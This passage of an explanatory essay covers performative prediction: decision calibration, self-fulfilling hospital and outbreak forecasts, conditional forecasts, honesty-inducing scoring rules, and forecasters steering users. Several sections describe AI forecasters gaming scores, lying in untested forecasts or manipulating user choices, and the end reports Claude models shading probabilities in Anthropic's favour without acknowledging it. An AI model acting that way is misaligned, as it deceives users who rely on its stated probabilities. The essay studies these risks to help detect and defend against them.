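1. Where the officials intervene, every forecast is at least 0.5, so the average forecast is too. Only 10% of these outbreaks spread, so the forecasts are too high by at least 0.4.
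2. Where they do not intervene, every forecast is below 0.5, but 70% of the outbreaks spread. The forecasts are too low by more than 0.2.
3. Every outbreak belongs to one of these groups, so at least one group has cases in it and is biased.

Choosing forecasts at random does not help. It only changes how many outbreaks fall into each group.

Retraining the system on new data doesn't help either. A model trained before the officials had any forecasts learns that 70% of outbreaks spread. It forecasts 0.7, the officials intervene, and the rate falls to 10%. The retrained model forecasts 0.1, the officials stop intervening, and the rate returns to 70%, a cycle that can repeat indefinitely. In the hospital, by contrast, retraining settles immediately, at 0.3 if the original forecast was below 0.5 and at 0.9 otherwise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, in general, repeated retraining converges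 if outcomes respond weakly and gradually enough to changes in the model. The outbreak case doesn't meet this condition because the officials' response changes abruptly.

### Do correct public forecasts exist?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to any forecast published with authority and so change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a graph is enough to show this. The forecast is on the horizontal axis and the resulting event rate is on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast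 equals the event rate. The officials' graph jumps over the diagonal at 0.5. The hospital's graph also jumps, but it meets the diagonal on both sides of the jump.

If the officials responded more gradually, their forecaster could therefore give a forecast that matches how often outbreaks spread. If they follow the quantal-response model with η = 10, and the loss from intervening is half the loss from letting an outbreak spread, that forecast is about 0.46. The officials then intervene in 40% of cases, and 46% of outbreaks spread. But 0.46 is not the probability of spread under either action, so if an evaluator groups cases by the action taken, the forecasts are too high by 0.36 where the officials intervened and too low by 0.24 where they did not. Similar gaps appeared in the earlier example of 200 patients because the doctor had private knowledge, while here they appear because the action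 changes the outcome. An evaluator cannot tell from the log alone which explanation is right.

The work of the 1950s proved that such forecasts exist without giving an efficient way to find them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplies one, and it works even if outcomes jump. Perdomo considers a list of tests, each of which gives every case a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the forecast and on other facts about the case. Forecasts pass if the average of weight × (outcome − forecast) is close to zero for every test. The weights must change continuously with the forecast. One of the methods Perdomo uses works like this:

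1. For each forecast the system could give in a new case, add up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to past cases that the tests treat as similar.
2. If the total is still positive at a forecast of 1, state 1. If it is already negative at 0, state 0. Otherwise state a value at which the total is zero.
3. Observe the outcome, which the forecast may have influenced, and repeat.
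4. After enough cases, stop learning. For each new case, pick one of the forecasting rules used along the way at random and apply it.

Because the weights are continuous, the total cannot pass from positive to negative without reaching zero. Stating a forecast that makes the total zero keeps the accumulated error small, however the outcome responds to the forecast. With ten tests and 100,000 cases, Perdomo's bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.04 with 95% confidence.

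This is consistent with the proof about the officials because the two results concern different tests. Suppose the forecaster says 0.5 for a third of outbreaks, chosen at random, and 0.4999 for the rest. The officials intervene in a third of cases, so the share of outbreaks that spread is 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.5. A continuous test gives almost the same weight to 0.5 and 0.4999, so errors of −0.4 in a third of cases cancel errors of +0.2 in the other two thirds. When decision calibration checks the cases where the officials intervene, it gives full weight to forecasts of 0.5 and none to forecasts of 0.4999. Its weight jumps exactly where their action changes, and Perdomo's guarantee does not cover such a test. Smoothing the groups would let these forecasts pass, but it would be justified only if the officials responded gradually.

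Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can pass every continuous test and still have the worst possible accuracy. In the example, an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a number just above it passes all the continuous tests to within any tolerance. The forecaster's mean squared error is about 0.25, which is as high as any fixed forecast's. Always forecasting 0 would reduce the error to 0.01 by making the event almost impossible, and always forecasting 1 would do the same by making it almost certain.

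### Accurate models that harm patients

The hospital example is extreme, since all the patients were alike and the forecasts of 0.9 would have been badly wrong under the old policy of treating them. A model that was accurate before it was used can also do harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only patients forecast to have a good chance of surviving six months. The model bases its forecasts on how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it was helping.

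In an invented example, the hospital has equal numbers of each type of patient and treats those whose forecast is above 0.5.

| Tumour | Forecast survival | Survival when everyone was treated | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast-growing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. Medical researchers often judge such models by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two types of patient now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was working better.

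Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider two groups of patients. The old policy treats everyone or no one, the new policy uses a model's forecasts to treat only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. The model then harms a group exactly when it takes away a treatment that helped them or gives them one that hurts them. If the hospital treats the patients forecast to do well, and the treatment makes nobody's outcome worse, the model's AUC cannot fall. These results hold no matter how accurate the model was on historical data. In some simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

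Useful models can look bad for the same reason. Suppose half the patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10% risk, and doctors start giving the high-risk half a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

Calibration is more informative here, at least at first. In the radiotherapy example, the forecast for untreated patients is still 0.4 but only 20% survive, so a test by action finds a bias of 0.2. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment either stays the same or makes no difference. A model that passes both before and after deployment has therefore changed no outcomes. A model that fails after deployment may have improved outcomes, and the direction of the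 bias can help show whether it has. Fewer heart attacks than forecast suggest that the policy is helping, while fewer survivors suggest that it is doing harm. Neither result is conclusive, because other treatments or the mix of patients may have changed in the meantime.

Retraining on the new data removes even this clue. The model would then forecast 0.2 for patients with fast-growing tumours and pass every later test, while the hospital kept withholding radiotherapy from them. The evaluator should therefore keep the record from before deployment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but that can work only while there are still some outcomes those decisions didn't influence.

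### One forecast for each action

The doctors need to know how many patients would die with care and how many without it. A conditional forecast gives a probability for each action the user might take. For the doctors, the correct probabilities are 0.3 with care and 0.9 without it. For the officials, they are 0.1 with intervention and 0.7 without it. These stay correct whatever the user does, so the officials' forecast is no longer self-defeating. Climate scientists already forecast this way when they estimate future temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

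Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove when this solution is available. Once the action is known, the forecast must make no further difference to the outcome. If one knows only which factors can influence which, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, since any other connection between forecast and outcome allows a situation in which every conditional forecast is wrong. The condition can fail in two ways:

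- The forecast may affect the outcome by some route other than the action. A patient who hears that survival is unlikely even with care may give up on rehabilitation. The forecaster can deal with this by treating rehabilitation as part of the action and forecasting each combination separately.
- Something the forecaster does not know may influence both the action and the outcome. Suppose doctors prefer to give care to patients who look strong, and a gloomier forecast makes them more selective. The patients who still get care are then stronger on average and fewer of them die, so mortality with care depends on the forecast.

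With conditional forecasts, the promise that users cannot do better by switching to another decision rule can again be read causally. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2023) take a list of objectives and a list of alternative decision rules, and require the predicted loss to match the loss that would actually result, both from best responding to the forecasts and from following each alternative rule. By Zhao and colleagues' argument, no rule on the list would then actually have done better than best responding. The objectives can even conflict, as when one user wants to make an event more likely and another wants to prevent it.

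Conditional forecasts need to be more than right on average for each action, as an example adapted from Kim and Perdomo shows. Two support programmes each suit one of two types of student. Students graduate 80% of the time in the programme that suits them and 20% of the time in the other. A school assigns programmes at random, so half the students of each type and half of those in each programme graduate. A standard statistical model with one effect for type and another for programme estimates both effects as zero and forecasts 0.5 for everyone in either programme. These forecasts are unbiased for each type and each programme but useless for choosing between programmes. They fail Kim and Perdomo's requirement if the list of decision rules includes giving every student the suitable programme, because the model predicts that half would graduate under that rule when 80% would.

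Kim and Perdomo prove that a system can use cases in which the decision was assigned at random to learn forecasts that meet their requirement. The number of cases it needs grows only slowly as the lists of objectives and alternative rules get longer. Random assignment is a demanding condition, and without it people can misread even a good conditional forecast.

### A correlation that looks like an effect

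FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example in its 2026 article *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages, first assuming that the United States passed a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and then that it did not. The model answered 62% with the law and 8% without it. A policymaker might conclude that the law would make a disaster almost eight times as likely.

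The model's explanation shows that its forecasts reflect the circumstances that would lead to the law, rather than the law's effect. The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. According to its explanation, a hostile government would pass one only after some great shock, which would also make large damages likely. The forecasts are consistent with a law that has no effect. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a shock, which raises the probability of large damages from 7% to 65%. About half of all shocks lead to the law, and 95% of the cases in which the law passes follow a shock. The probability of large damages is then 62% if the law passes and 8% if it doesn't.

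Both forecasts could be right about which events occur together. An insurer who hears that the law has passed should use the 62%, but a policymaker deciding whether to pass it should not, because passing the law does not cause the shock. An evaluator who could collect many such cases would find the forecasts unbiased within each action, even though they are wrong about what the action does. This is the second way Boeken and colleagues' condition can fail, because the shock influences both the law and the damages.

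FutureSearch tries to fix this by restricting the question and changing the instructions. It requires a specific person who will soon make a choice that is hard to reverse and who supplies the context. It then tells its forecaster to imagine advising that person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. This is sensible because it discourages the model from inferring a shock from the choice. FutureSearch says the result appears to work as well as a great human forecaster giving advice, but it bases this on the reasoning it has observed, and it concedes that the changes did not fix the pause law example.

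FutureSearch applied the method to grants in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. It forecast whether 18 AI safety projects would achieve a specified kind of influence by the end of 2028, at three levels of funding each. For ControlAI, a group that campaigns among parliamentarians, the forecast was 39% with no donation from the user, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. FutureSearch expresses confidence in these numbers because its forecaster has outperformed leading AI agents on thousands of other questions. That record is evidence that the forecaster can predict events, but much weaker evidence that the money would cause the 31-point difference between the lowest and highest forecasts. Even after 2028, each project will have received only one level of funding, so at least two of its three forecasts will remain untested.

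### Rewarding honest conditional forecasts

A forecaster can also lie in forecasts that are never tested. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that the user makes only one decision, so only one of the conditional forecasts can be checked against an outcome, and an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer ensures honesty. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which the user wants an event to happen. It has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under the other. An honest forecaster leads the user to take the better action and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who falsely gives that action a 20% chance leads the user to take the other one, for which the forecast of 25% is correct, and gets 0.19. The lie improves the score because the event is easier to predict under the second action and the false forecast is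 never tested.

The same could happen in the hospital. Suppose a system forecasts that 95% of patients would die with care and 90% without it. Doctors who want to save lives then withhold care, 90% of the patients die, and the system's expected Brier score is 0.09. Honest forecasts would have scored 0.21, which is worse.

Boeken and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If nothing is known about how forecasts lead to actions, the usual scores cannot guarantee honest forecasts, even when the outcomes are observed. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under one action and a 10% chance under another, and the user chooses the second action only if the forecaster says the event has a 20% chance under it. That false forecast has an expected score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.25 expected from telling the truth, because the truth leads the user to choose the first action. Giving every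 action some chance of being taken does not by itself remove the problem.

Their two repairs change how the forecaster is rewarded. One applies when the user chooses the best action according to the forecasts. It gives the forecaster the user's payoff plus a bonus for accuracy, which must be too small to outweigh the difference in payoff between any two actions. In the hospital, suppose the payoff is 1 for each survivor and the bonus is half of one minus the squared error. Honest forecasts earn 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 1.095 per patient on average, and the lie about care earns 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.555. The forecaster now does best by leading the doctors to the better action and stating its true mortality. But whoever sets the reward must know the user's payoffs and the smallest difference in payoff between actions, which is possible for one hospital but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

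The other repair takes away the advantage of easy events. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the true probability under the action taken. The last term is lower for events that are easier to predict, so Boeken and colleagues score only an estimate of the first. If n cases with the same forecast p and the same action have event rate ȳ, the estimate is

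(p − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

The correction on the right removes the part of the gap that chance would produce on average. For example, if 34 of 100 patients die after a forecast of 0.3, the estimate is 0.0016 − 0.0023 = −0.0007, which is no evidence of an error. The estimate is close to what decision calibration already measures, since both depend on the gap between forecast and outcome among cases where the same action was taken.

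It also has the same blind spot. A system that lies about what mortality would be with care, but tells the truth about what it would be without care, gets the same expected score of zero as an honest system, because the repair removes the reward for lying without adding a penalty. Scoring the system by the user's payoff does penalize this lie, because the lie changes the decision, but it doesn't penalize lies that leave the decision the same. If the user always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can give the forecaster a strict incentive to tell the truth about the other actions.

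### Trying the other action at random

An evaluator can use random exceptions, like the earlier loans to applicants whom the lender would normally refuse, to test the remaining forecasts. Chance decides the action in these cases, so hidden causes such as a doctor's preference for strong patients cannot influence it, and the difference in outcomes measures the effect of the action. The evaluator can then compare each conditional forecast with the event rate in these cases.

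Boeken and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2011, that can also make forecasters honest by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. If the doctors choose the action that looks worse for 5% of patients, each of those patients' scores is multiplied by 20. On average, the forecasts for both actions then count equally, whichever action the doctors prefer. In the hospital example, the honest forecasts have an expected total of 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, and the lie about care raises it to 0.72. The method still requires that the forecast affect outcomes only through the action, and the large weights make the scores noisy if one action is very rare.

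The same idea appears in decision markets, where traders bet on what would happen under each option and the organizer uses the prices to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast does not reliably reward honest traders, while a random rule that gives every option some chance can. Under such a rule, the organizer must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out this disadvantage and proposes asking instead for forecasts of a proxy that everyone can observe whatever the decision, although the result then depends on how good the proxy is.

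Withholding action to test a forecast can do great harm. If honest forecasts lead the hospital to give care, withholding it from a random 5% of 1,000 patients would cause 30 extra deaths, which no hospital should accept. Leaving a random 5% of 1,000 outbreaks alone would let 30 more of them spread. To detect a bias of 0.05 in their forecast of 0.7, the officials would have to leave about 660 outbreaks alone, and about 400 more would spread as a result. Detecting a bias of 0.2 would require leaving only about 40 alone, and about 25 more would spread.

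Random trials are easiest to justify when the forecasts imply that the choice hardly matters, and these trials can also expose the most damaging false forecasts. The dishonest system in the hospital forecasts that care raises mortality from 90% to 95%. If that were true, giving care to 20 random patients would cause about one extra death. The system forecasts 19 deaths among them, but only about six would occur, so the doctors would learn almost at once that care works. Such trials would not catch a system that exaggerates the difference between actions, because doctors would think the other action too dangerous to try.

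Randomizing grants has a smaller downside, but the evidence accumulates slowly. FutureSearch forecasts that full funding would raise a project's chance of success from 33% to 47% on average. A funder who tossed a coin between full funding and none would need roughly 360 projects for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 18 projects, the effect would be too small to distinguish from chance.

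Another option is to randomize who sees the forecasts and leave the decisions to the users. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. Comparing the two sets of patients shows whether the model improves outcomes, including any effects the forecast has other than by changing the treatment. Such a trial would have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example without requiring anyone to order a treatment they thought was wrong. However, it does not test each conditional forecast, so a system could pass by being right about common decisions even if it were badly wrong about an action that doctors almost never take.

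## Whether the standard stops a forecaster from steering its users

A forecaster steers its users when it chooses forecasts for the responses they will produce as well as for their accuracy. It can withhold information by giving vague forecasts when it could give sharp ones. If its forecasts affect outcomes, it can also choose among several that would each come true if given. Decision calibration limits how much information the forecaster can withhold, but when several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, it doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing a harmful one.

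### Withholding information

Suppose a garage offers a free AI inspection that forecasts the probability that a car has a hidden fault. Out of 1,000 cars, 300 have the fault, and the system can always identify them. Owners pay for a repair if the forecast is 0.5 or more, because a needless repair costs them as much as a missed fault. The garage earns a fee for every repair, and everyone eventually learns which cars were faulty.

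| Forecasts | Cars repaired | Right decisions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for faulty cars, 0 for the others | 300 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 for 600 cars, including every faulty one, and 0 for the other 400 | 600 | 700 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 for every car | 0 | 700 | 0.21 |

All three sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and so decision calibrated for every owner. In the second row, half of the 600 cars with a forecast of 0.5 are faulty and none of the others are. Yet these forecasts double the garage's repairs and leave the owners no better off than if they had repaired nothing. By the earlier measure of usefulness, the value of the forecasts falls from 1 to 0. At 0.5, owners are indifferent between repairing and not repairing, but the garage could make them prefer repair by giving 588 cars a forecast of 0.51, and it would lose only 12 repairs.

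The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow used the same numbers in 2011 to introduce Bayesian persuasion. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, but the prosecutor can design an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60% of all defendants. The prosecutor has to commit to the design in advance and report whatever the investigation finds, because otherwise the judge would have no reason to believe the report.

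A calibration test can replace that commitment. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study users who know nothing about how a forecaster works. These users compare its past forecasts with outcomes, take new forecasts at face value as long as the record passes, and ignore them otherwise. If losing the users' trust hurts the forecaster enough, its best long-run payoff equals what it could have got by committing in advance. The garage therefore doesn't need to tell anyone its method, as long as its record passes the test.

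### What the standard rules out

The garage cannot sell more than 600 repairs without failing the test, because only 300 cars are faulty and at least half of the repaired cars must be. Otherwise the average forecast for the repaired cars would exceed their fault rate. In general, if users act at a threshold t and the event rate is r, a forecaster that passes can make them act in at most a fraction r/t of cases. It also cannot leave them worse off than if they had always taken the best single action.

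Jain and Perchet describe the forecasts that can pass in the long run as exactly those a forecaster could produce by merging groups of honest forecasts and stating the average of each merged group. A forecaster can therefore pass with forecasts that are vaguer than its honest ones, but not with exaggerated ones. In their example, the honest chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The forecaster can pass by stating 60% for a group with two wet-day cases for every dry-day case, and 40% for a group with the opposite ratio, but it fails if it states 100% and 0%.

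Demanding full calibration would not help the owners, because the garage's forecasts are already fully calibrated. Tang and colleagues point out that one can turn decision-calibrated forecasts into fully calibrated ones that lead to the same actions. For a single user, one can do this by replacing each forecast with the average forecast across all cases that lead to the same action.

Merging also limits a forecaster to steering with information it has. If the garage's system could only sort cars into a group with a 20% fault rate and a group with 40%, no honest average would reach 0.5 and nobody would buy a repair. So the better a system becomes at forecasting, the more it can steer its users.

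The forecaster also doesn't need to know the true probabilities at the start. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from past cases how to serve the sender's goal while staying decision calibrated. It works like a game in which one player adjusts a mixture of candidate forecasters to raise the sender's payoff, and the other finds the action with the worst bias and increases the penalty for it. With one user, the result nearly matches what a sender who knew the true distribution could achieve with the same candidates. Halving the permitted shortfall takes about 16 times as many cases.

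Tang and colleagues have benevolent uses in mind, such as a government that issues crop forecasts so that farmers don't all plant the same thing. Their algorithm would work equally well for the garage. It requires the sender's forecasts to be decision calibrated, and it chooses among the forecasts that meet this requirement according to the sender's goal.

A record of forecasts and outcomes cannot show whether a vague forecaster is withholding information, because a system that couldn't tell the 600 cars apart would produce the same record. One warning sign is a cluster of forecasts at or just above the threshold where users start to act. An honest forecaster has no particular reason to produce such a cluster, although it could happen by chance or through rounding, especially if the threshold is a round number like 50%.

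### When the test tolerates some error

Every practical test allows some miscalibration, and a forecaster can use that allowance to steer its users. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out the best way for a forecaster to do this under a fixed limit on expected calibration error. When the forecaster's payoff depends only on the user's response, the forecasts that serve it best are too high at the upper end of the scale, too low at the lower end and perfectly calibrated in between.

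Suppose the tolerance is 0.05. The garage can give 700 of 1,000 cars a forecast of 0.5, although only 300 of them, or 43%, are faulty. The gap of 0.071 on 70% of the cars averages to 0.05 over all the cars, which is the full tolerance. The garage sells 100 more repairs, and the owners are right about only 600 cars, 100 fewer than if they had ignored the system. Each 0.01 of tolerance lets the garage sell another 20 repairs per 1,000 cars. An evaluator who suspects a conflict of interest should therefore set a tighter tolerance than usual and collect the larger record it requires.

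However, the shape of the errors is not evidence of steering. Feng and Tang note that earlier researchers found similar errors at both ends of the scale in ordinary neural networks.

### Choosing which forecast comes true

Rewarding accuracy discourages a forecaster from withholding information when its forecasts don't affect the outcomes. The garage's vague forecasts have a Brier score of 0.15, while the honest ones have a perfect score of 0. When forecasts do influence outcomes, the same reward can work against users.

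In the earlier hospital example, doctors withhold intensive care when the forecast probability of death is 0.5 or more. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 both come true, because 30% of patients die with intensive care and 90% die without it. A forecast p that comes true has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 0.3 and 0.09 at 0.9. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster that maximizes its accuracy forecasts 0.9 and more patients die, even though it isn't designed to harm them and its forecasts are correct.

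Training on old records does not create this incentive, because no forecast can change an outcome that has already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways it could still arise. A model might search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might also learn from historical data to aim for good scores, and keep doing so once its forecasts influence outcomes. Selection between models could have the same effect. If a developer tries several versions in hospitals and keeps the one with the best live score, it will keep the version that forecasts 0.9, even if no version represents its own influence.

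When forecasts have only a partial influence, score-seeking leads to exaggeration. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an event whose probability drifts towards whatever the forecaster states. Suppose the probability would be 0.6 without any influence, and a forecast p moves it a quarter of the way towards p. It becomes 0.45 + 0.25p, and the expected Brier score is

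0.5p² − 0.65p + 0.45

This is lowest at p = 0.65, although only a forecast of 0.6 would match how often the event then happens. At 0.65 the event happens 61.25% of the time, so the forecasts are too high by 0.0375. With about 1,300 cases for the action concerned, a test of decision calibration would have an 80% chance of detecting this error. The standard can therefore catch a forecaster that overstates probabilities to push outcomes, but not one that picks the worse of two forecasts when each would match the frequency it leads to.

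### Scoring rules that remove the incentive

Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount and fine it according to how far its forecast is from the probability the event would have had without the forecaster's influence. The forecaster then does best by stating that probability. But the auditor has to know that probability, or at least be more likely to notice larger departures from it. Chan also concedes that it is unclear how to fine an AI system this way.

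Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for yes-or-no events, a score can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is as close to coming true as desired, provided the forecaster's influence is bounded. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even such a score would not solve the hospital's problem, because forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 both come true already. The gap-based score from Boeken and colleagues would not solve it either, because it rates the two forecasts equally.

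Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete by giving conditional forecasts. Each forecaster's reward is its accuracy under the action the user chooses, minus the average accuracy of its rivals under that action. Steering the user to an action with more predictable results improves every forecaster's accuracy equally, so it no longer increases any forecaster's reward.

The hospital example shows how this works. Suppose the doctors use the most hopeful forecast they receive for each action.

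1. Both forecasters falsely state that 95% of patients would die with care, and truthfully that 90% would die without it. The doctors withhold care. The forecasters are equally accurate, so each earns zero.
2. One of them switches to the truth, that 30% would die with care. The doctors now give care, and 30% of the patients die.
3. The honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.21 and the other's is about 0.63, so the honest one gains 0.42 by switching.

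The pair of false forecasts is therefore unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only those with this competitive form can achieve that result. Honesty about the rejected actions neither raises nor lowers the forecasters' scores. If the doctors are willing to choose at random among a few acceptable actions, the method rewards honesty about all of those actions, and the doctors never have to try a terrible one.

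The result requires conditional forecasts. If each forecaster instead states a single probability of death, and the doctors act on the average, competition can reward the steering it was meant to prevent. Suppose both forecasters state 0.3. Either can gain by switching to 0.9, which raises the average to 0.6. The doctors then withhold care, 90% of the patients die, and the forecaster that switched beats its rival by 0.36.

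Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training rewarded models for influencing the user's choice. Models trained on accuracy alone became very accurate about the chosen action and much less accurate about the others, and the user's benefit stopped growing. With competition, accuracy improved for all actions and the user's benefit kept growing. Competitive training also largely removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

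The theory assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knew more than its rivals about a particular action, its lead would be largest when the user took that action, which could again give it a reason to steer users toward it. The simulation gave some evidence against this worry because it used pairs of forecasts that differed slightly, but the forecasts came from the same model. Nobody knows yet whether the method works for large models and real decisions.

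### Testing against what the auditor knows

Multicalibration, or calibration within many overlapping groups, gives an auditor some protection against withholding. Suppose the auditor of the garage knows each car's mileage. Of the 400 high-mileage cars, 60% are faulty, and of the 600 low-mileage cars, 10% are. The auditor now requires that, for each action, the forecasts be right on average within each mileage group.

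The garage's best plan is to give every high-mileage car a forecast of 0.6, so that the owners repair all 400. It gives 0.5 to 120 of the low-mileage cars, including all 60 faulty ones, and 0 to the rest. Total repairs fall from 600 to 520, and the owners are right about 780 cars instead of 700.

But owners who knew only the mileage would also be right about 780 cars. The stronger test guarantees that owners do at least as well as they would with the auditor's information alone, and a steering forecaster can keep them from doing any better. If that information would never change a decision by itself, the test gives no protection. For example, if mileage only separated the cars into two equal groups with fault rates of 40% and 20%, the garage could still sell 600 repairs.

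An auditor with access to the system's inputs can also train a separate model on them and check whether it can tell faulty cars from sound ones among those with the same forecast. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) similarly requires that, among all cases with the same forecast, no model in a chosen class can predict the outcomes with a smaller squared error than the forecast itself. The garage's system would fail, because half of the 600 cars are faulty and its inputs show which. This is the most direct test of whether a forecaster is withholding information, but it works only if the auditor's model can extract the same information from the inputs. The auditor may not have a model that can do this for the most capable AI systems.

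None of this stops a forecaster from making a harmful choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. Perdomo shows that such a choice can pass every multicalibration test. In the hospital example, the forecast of 0.9 is right for both young and old patients because the doctors withhold care from both groups.

### Second opinions

Users can recover some of what one forecaster withholds by consulting another. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated rain forecasters over a period divided into thirds.

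| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Forecaster B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Actual frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last row follows from the other two. B is calibrated, so it rains on 2/3 of the days in the first third. A is also calibrated, so it rains on 1/3 of the days in the first and middle thirds combined, which means it never rains in the middle third. A user who prepares for rain when its probability exceeds 1/2 can now take the right precautions in each period, although neither forecaster stated a probability below 1/3.

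The forecasts usually leave several patterns of outcomes possible, so Guo and colleagues recommend the rule with the best guaranteed payoff across all of them. If the forecasts are exactly calibrated, this guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from following the best single forecaster, and users can learn the rule without seeing any outcomes. The guaranteed payoff can still be lower than what users could achieve if they knew what information each forecaster had.

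The method depends on the forecasters being vague about different cases. Two garages that used the same AI system, or shared the same interest in selling repairs, might give 0.5 to the same 600 cars, and comparing them would reveal nothing. Agreement between independent forecasters can be uninformative too. Collina and colleagues describe an event that happens exactly when two coin tosses differ, with two people who each see one of the tosses. Each honestly states 50% and learns nothing from hearing the other agree, though they could predict the event with certainty by pooling what they saw.

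An auditor can also use the second forecaster to test the first, by requiring the first forecaster's probabilities to be right on average within each combination of its action group and the second forecaster's advice. As with mileage, this guarantees users what they could have learned from the second forecaster anyway. The test is most useful when the second forecaster is nearly as good as the first and has no stake in what users do.

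### Users who forecast the forecaster

A user who deals with the same adviser repeatedly could forecast its behaviour instead of trusting what it says. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) studies repeated games of this kind, in which a learner faces an opponent that knows how the learner behaves and plans ahead. Earlier work showed that a learner who best responds to calibrated forecasts of the opponent's moves has low swap regret, which prevents the opponent from earning much more than its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a strategy in advance.

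Users can't be protected further than this, because the opponent can always commit in advance to a method of forecasting. The garage gets 600 repairs by doing that, so even very careful owners would be no better protected than owners who only check its record.

A user who learns less carefully can do worse than one who trusts a calibrated forecaster. Fikioris and colleagues describe a game in which a standard learning method has low external regret over every stretch of play, yet the opponent earns an average of 1/2 per round, more than its Stackelberg value of 1/3. Jain and Perchet find the same weakness in users who favour whichever action has done best so far. An informed forecaster can get at least the persuasion payoff from them, and sometimes more.

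The user's own forecasts must also be partly random, like those of any forecaster who faces an adversary. A limited budget, such as a cap on how many patients a hospital can treat in a year, adds a further difficulty. When several forecasts lead to the same cautious action, their errors may cancel out, so that the user is safe from manipulation but never discovers a better action that its budget would allow some of the time. Fikioris and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids both problems, but it needs many rounds, and after each one it must learn what every possible action would have earned. An advertising platform can meet these conditions, but someone who asks a chatbot about a visa cannot.

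### Whether deployed models steer

No published study appears to have shown a deployed model merging cases to push users over a threshold, or choosing a self-fulfilling forecast to improve its score. There is better evidence that a model's stated probabilities can shift with interests that should not affect them.

In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, after mentioning that the user was considering investing in one of six AI companies. A lower probability makes the investment look safer. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its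 reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the number.

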